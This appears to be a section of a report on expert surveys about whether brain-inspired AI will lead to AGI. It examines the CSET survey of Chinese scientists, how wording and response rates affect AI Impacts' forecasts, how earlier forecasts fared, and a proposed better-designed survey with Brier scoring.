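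The specialists may be right, since they know more than outsiders about what their methods can do. But people also often join a field because they already think it will succeed, and the survey answers can't show how much each of these contributes to the specialists' confidence. The divide was more extreme in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where 46% of the respondents from AGI conferences chose whole brain emulation, but nobody in the group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI researchers did.

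The generalists' 64% is more informative than the specialists' 83% because generalists had less to gain from the answer. Sixteen people from outside the field and 20 specialists thought that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, so in 2020 the view had supporters beyond a few prominent advocates, including among mainstream computer scientists. It is unknown how common the view was among the people who did not reply.

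### Later reports and the nearest equivalent survey

On its page for the report, CSET writes cautiously that "some Chinese scientists" in the program believe AGI may someday come from it. The 49 answers can't support a stronger claim. A year later, Hannas and Chang made one, presenting the 74% as the view of "China's AI scientists" and omitting the sample size, the response rate and the word "someday".

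They also supported the figure with quotations from five leading researchers, but only one clearly connects brain-like technology with AGI. Shi Luping, who leads brain-inspired computing research at Tsinghua University, said that artificial neurons and synapses could now match the brain's energy use, which made it "the best time" to develop AGI. Xu Bo described "autonomous evolution" as a bridge to general AI, and Tan Tieniu called the step from narrow to general AI an inevitable trend and a major challenge. Zeng Yi argued that general abilities might make a system more robust, and Huang Tiejun argued that people should build superintelligence. The quotations show that senior scientists took general AI seriously, but not that most researchers expected to get there by copying the brain.

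In 2022, Hannas and colleagues reused the 2020 figures, this time calling the data "indeterminate". They reported no new survey, and nobody appears to have published one repeating the question since. This is a serious gap because the respondents answered before ChatGPT and the Chinese language models that followed it. Some may have since decided that large language models will reach AGI first, or already have. Others may think that the remaining weaknesses of these models strengthen the case for studying the brain.

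The nearest equivalent is a 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun, which collected 1,032 valid answers between May and July. Most respondents were volunteers who found the survey online or through the messaging app WeChat, and only 29% worked in AI research or development. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI, meaning AGI or superintelligence, could be achieved at all, and more than 76% of the AI researchers and developers said yes.

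That is almost the same as CSET's 74%, but CSET's figure should have been clearly lower, because a person can think that AGI is possible without thinking that brain-inspired research will produce it. Many of CSET's respondents may have answered the easier question of whether AGI was possible. The samples were also very different, so the match could be a coincidence.

Zeng and Sun's results also show how wide a range of predictions CSET's "more than ten years" covers. The most common date their respondents gave for strong AI was 2050, and the next most common answer was "after 2120". In CSET's survey, both would have counted as more than ten years away, as would a prediction of 2031.

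Zeng and Sun also analyzed the answers of 63 participants with honors from Chinese scientific bodies. About 81% thought strong AI was possible, but only 5% thought autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030. In CSET's survey, about 13 of the 49 respondents (27%) seem to have expected AGI within ten years, or by 2030. The questions differed somewhat, and the honored scientists were probably more senior. Even so, the contrast suggests that CSET's respondents may have been unusually optimistic about how soon AGI would arrive.

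## How far such survey answers can be trusted

CSET asked its question once, in one wording, and most of the people it invited did not reply. The survey alone can't show how much the 74% depends on the wording or on who answered. Larger surveys of AI researchers give some idea. AI Impacts, a research group, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 that included experiments on wording. Most of its questions about progress ask when AI will reach some level of ability, not how, so its findings apply to questions about methods only by analogy.

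### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The team put one version of a question to some respondents and a nearly identical version to others.

One version of the question, with 1,714 answers, was about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774 answers, was about full automation of labor, which exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

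Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average probability reached 50%. That year was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

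In all three surveys, the forecast date for machines beating people at every occupation was more than 60 years later than the date for every task, so the gap is not a fluke of one sample. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects that the contrast "makes no sense". An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already beat them at every occupation.

Nobody knows why respondents answered differently about tasks and occupations. Only the version about tasks told them to assume that science continues without major disruption. The version about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made automation seem harder. In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may have considered physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or may have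 predicted when automation would be adopted, despite instructions to predict when it would be feasible.

A smaller change in the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents were given chances of 10%, 50% and 90% and named a year for each, while the other half were given fixed years and estimated the chance for each. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

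Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the result also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose one researcher is certain of 2030, another of 2040 and a third of 2100. Averaging their probability curves gives a 50% point of 2040, while averaging their dates gives 2057.

### What this implies for "lead to AGI"

Shifts of this size can turn a majority into a minority. If AI Impacts had asked whether machines would probably outdo people by 2075, the average 2023 forecast would have implied "yes" if the question was about tasks and "no" if it was about occupations.

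CSET's question avoids this problem because it had no deadline, so someone who expects AGI in 2047 and someone who expects it in 2116 can both answer "yes". But CSET left "lead to" undefined, and AI Impacts got inconsistent answers even from carefully defined questions. Respondents could have read "lead to" as contributing to AGI or as being enough to produce it, a much larger difference than the one between tasks and occupations. No experiment has measured how much this ambiguity changes the answers, so the 74% can't be corrected for it.

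Answers also depend on the level of ability respondents have in mind. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. CSET's phrase "human-equivalent intelligence or better" could refer to either level.

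The 2023 AI Impacts survey included one question about what drives progress. It asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs, such as funding, researchers' effort and better algorithms. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and less work on algorithms or less researcher effort the least. But so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question. If the answers are reliable, they are mildly discouraging for anyone hoping that a new idea from neuroscience will be decisive.

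Better wording would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organization and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

### Who replies

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, compared with 5.8% in CSET's survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a rate of 21% in 2016. AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied by offering $50, sending several reminders, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

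The team also looked up details of people who had not replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) reports that women were 66% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents educated in Asia expected machines to outdo people at all tasks 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

A rough calculation suggests that this second difference has little effect. If half of the invited researchers had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents instead of 50%. Correcting for those 8 percentage points would bring the average date forward by about 0.08 × 11 = 0.9 years, far less than the 69-year gap between the two wordings.

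Opinions are harder to check than demographics. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. But this doesn't show what the 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond believe. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research.

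These checks are reassuring about AI Impacts' surveys but not about CSET's, whose narrower subject was more likely to attract people who already believed in it.

### Whether specialists favor their own field

In the 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of the one conference devoted to human-level AI expected progress sooner, and were less uncertain, than attendees of the two general conferences. This fits Müller and Bostrom's survey, where support for brain emulation came from attendees of AGI conferences and not from the most-cited researchers. CSET's specialists leaned the same way, though that difference could be due to chance.

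None of these surveys can show whether an answer reflects bias or knowledge. Most recent forecasts predicted slower AI progress than occurred, so the attendees who in 2018 expected faster progress may simply have judged better.

Familiarity can also make people think their own work is unusually hard to automate. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work, ahead of science, health care and management. AI has since exceeded the forecasts most clearly in mathematics.

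### How earlier forecasts fared

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, after barely changing in the previous six years. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. The later survey covered more venues, but this does not explain the shift, because respondents from the two original venues gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Still, a forecast that moves this much in 14 months depends heavily on recent news.

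Opinion has not always moved in the same direction. Researchers in the subsequent surveys predicted later dates than the 2016 respondents had for 15 of 18 narrower milestones in the 2016 survey, and earlier dates for the other three.

The worst forecast so far was about mathematics. In 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In AI Impacts' newest survey, which more than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024, the median forecast was about 2054, if anything slightly later than before (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

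In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

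Todd's own predictions were also mostly too slow. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them depend on the same trend. If models improve faster than expected, the companies' revenue and the models' scores in mathematics and programming will all beat the forecasts, so these errors are not really separate. Forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

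At least one forecast, however, has been too fast so far. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent within about a year. Although both worked on the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at only about 65% of its pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%.

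### Doubts about scaling

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Some of the reasons people gave for such doubts no longer hold. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he suspected that they were poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew that objection because the models were now solving important open problems in mathematics. According to Todd, they had solved hundreds by October. AI systems had also reached about the level of skilled human forecasters.

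This does not show that the AAAI respondents were wrong. They were predicting whether scaling would produce AGI, and no system has reached AGI on the stricter definitions. People who doubt scaling can still argue that models do not keep learning after training, but they can no longer argue that models cannot make discoveries.

It is also unclear how much of the progress counts as scaling. Todd attributes it to training on more data, reinforcement learning, more computation for each question, and software that lets models act as agents. A respondent who took "scaling" to mean only larger models and more data could argue that the successes of 2026 required more than scaling. But none of the other three factors came from a new finding about the brain, so even that argument would give little support to brain-inspired AI.

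### Why predictions about methods are hard to score

The Brier score measures how accurate a dated forecast was. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, which scores (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86.

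*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast scores 0.16, although the question was easier because it had a later deadline and a looser condition.

The claim that brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI has no date, so nothing that happens can prove it false. If AGI arrives, people will still disagree about which method deserves the credit, as they do about the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and companies may not reveal enough about their systems to settle it. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts even for AGI dates. There are even fewer for methods. One rare example is Todd's prediction that all four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, which has held so far by Todd's own account.

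### A better version of the 2020 question

A new survey could avoid most of these problems. It would need a testable definition of AGI, such as a full score on all ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Respondents would divide 100% probability among the outcomes possible by December 31, 2040. The table gives an invented example of one person's answers.

| Outcome by the end of 2040 | Example answer |
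|---|---|
| No AI system has reached AGI | 30% |
| The first AGI is a successor to today's language models, with no decisive part from brain research | 45% |
| The first AGI is a successor to today's language models, with a decisive part from brain research | 12% |
| The first AGI is a network designed throughout to match the brain's computations | 4% |
| The first AGI is a whole brain emulation | 1% |
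| The first AGI came about in some other way | 8% |

This person gives AGI a 70% chance. If AGI arrives, the chance that brain research supplied something decisive is (12 + 4 + 1)/70, or 24%, and the chance that the system is closely modeled on a brain is 5/70, or 7%. The same person could have honestly answered "yes" to CSET in 2020.

Survey questions need options for no AGI and for AGI by routes other than brain-inspired research, so that people who expect those outcomes can assign them a probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticizes that panel for making respondents choose between three fixed scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress.

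The organizers could draw names at random from a list of everyone in China who had published at chosen AI and neuroscience venues in the past two years. Estimating a percentage to within 5 points takes about 385 answers (1.96² × 0.25/0.05²). At AI Impacts' response rate, the organizers would need to send roughly 2,600 invitations. Specialists in brain-inspired AI should count only in proportion to their share of the list.

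The organizers could also offer a random group much more than $50, as AI Impacts suggests, and check whether the extra people this attracts answer differently. They could measure the effect of wording by giving half the respondents a different definition of AGI.

The rule for judging the outcome has to be public before anyone answers the survey. A part of the system would count as coming from brain research if the developers' records showed that a particular finding about brains guided its design. The part would count as decisive if a smaller version of the system scored at least 5 points lower with an ordinary part in its place, at equal size and computing power. Five judges from both fields, named in advance, would decide by majority. If the developers refused to open their records, the judges would score only whether AGI had arrived.

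The score adds up the squared errors across all six outcomes:

*S* = Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

Here *p*ₖ is the probability given to outcome *k*, and *o*ₖ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The person in the example would score 0.42 if language models reached artificial general intelligence without brain research playing a decisive part, and 1.24 if a network designed throughout to match the brain reached it. Someone who gave all six outcomes equal probability would score 0.83 in either case.

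AI forecasters could also answer the question, but it is partly conditional, since it concerns how AGI will have come about if it arrives. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the types on which AI forecasters have not yet been proven.

A single result in 2040 would also show little about who forecasts well, so the survey should include questions with earlier deadlines, such as whether, by the end of 2028, a brain-inspired network with 10 billion parameters will beat an ordinary one trained with equal computing power. Respondents who did well on those questions would deserve more weight on the question about AGI.
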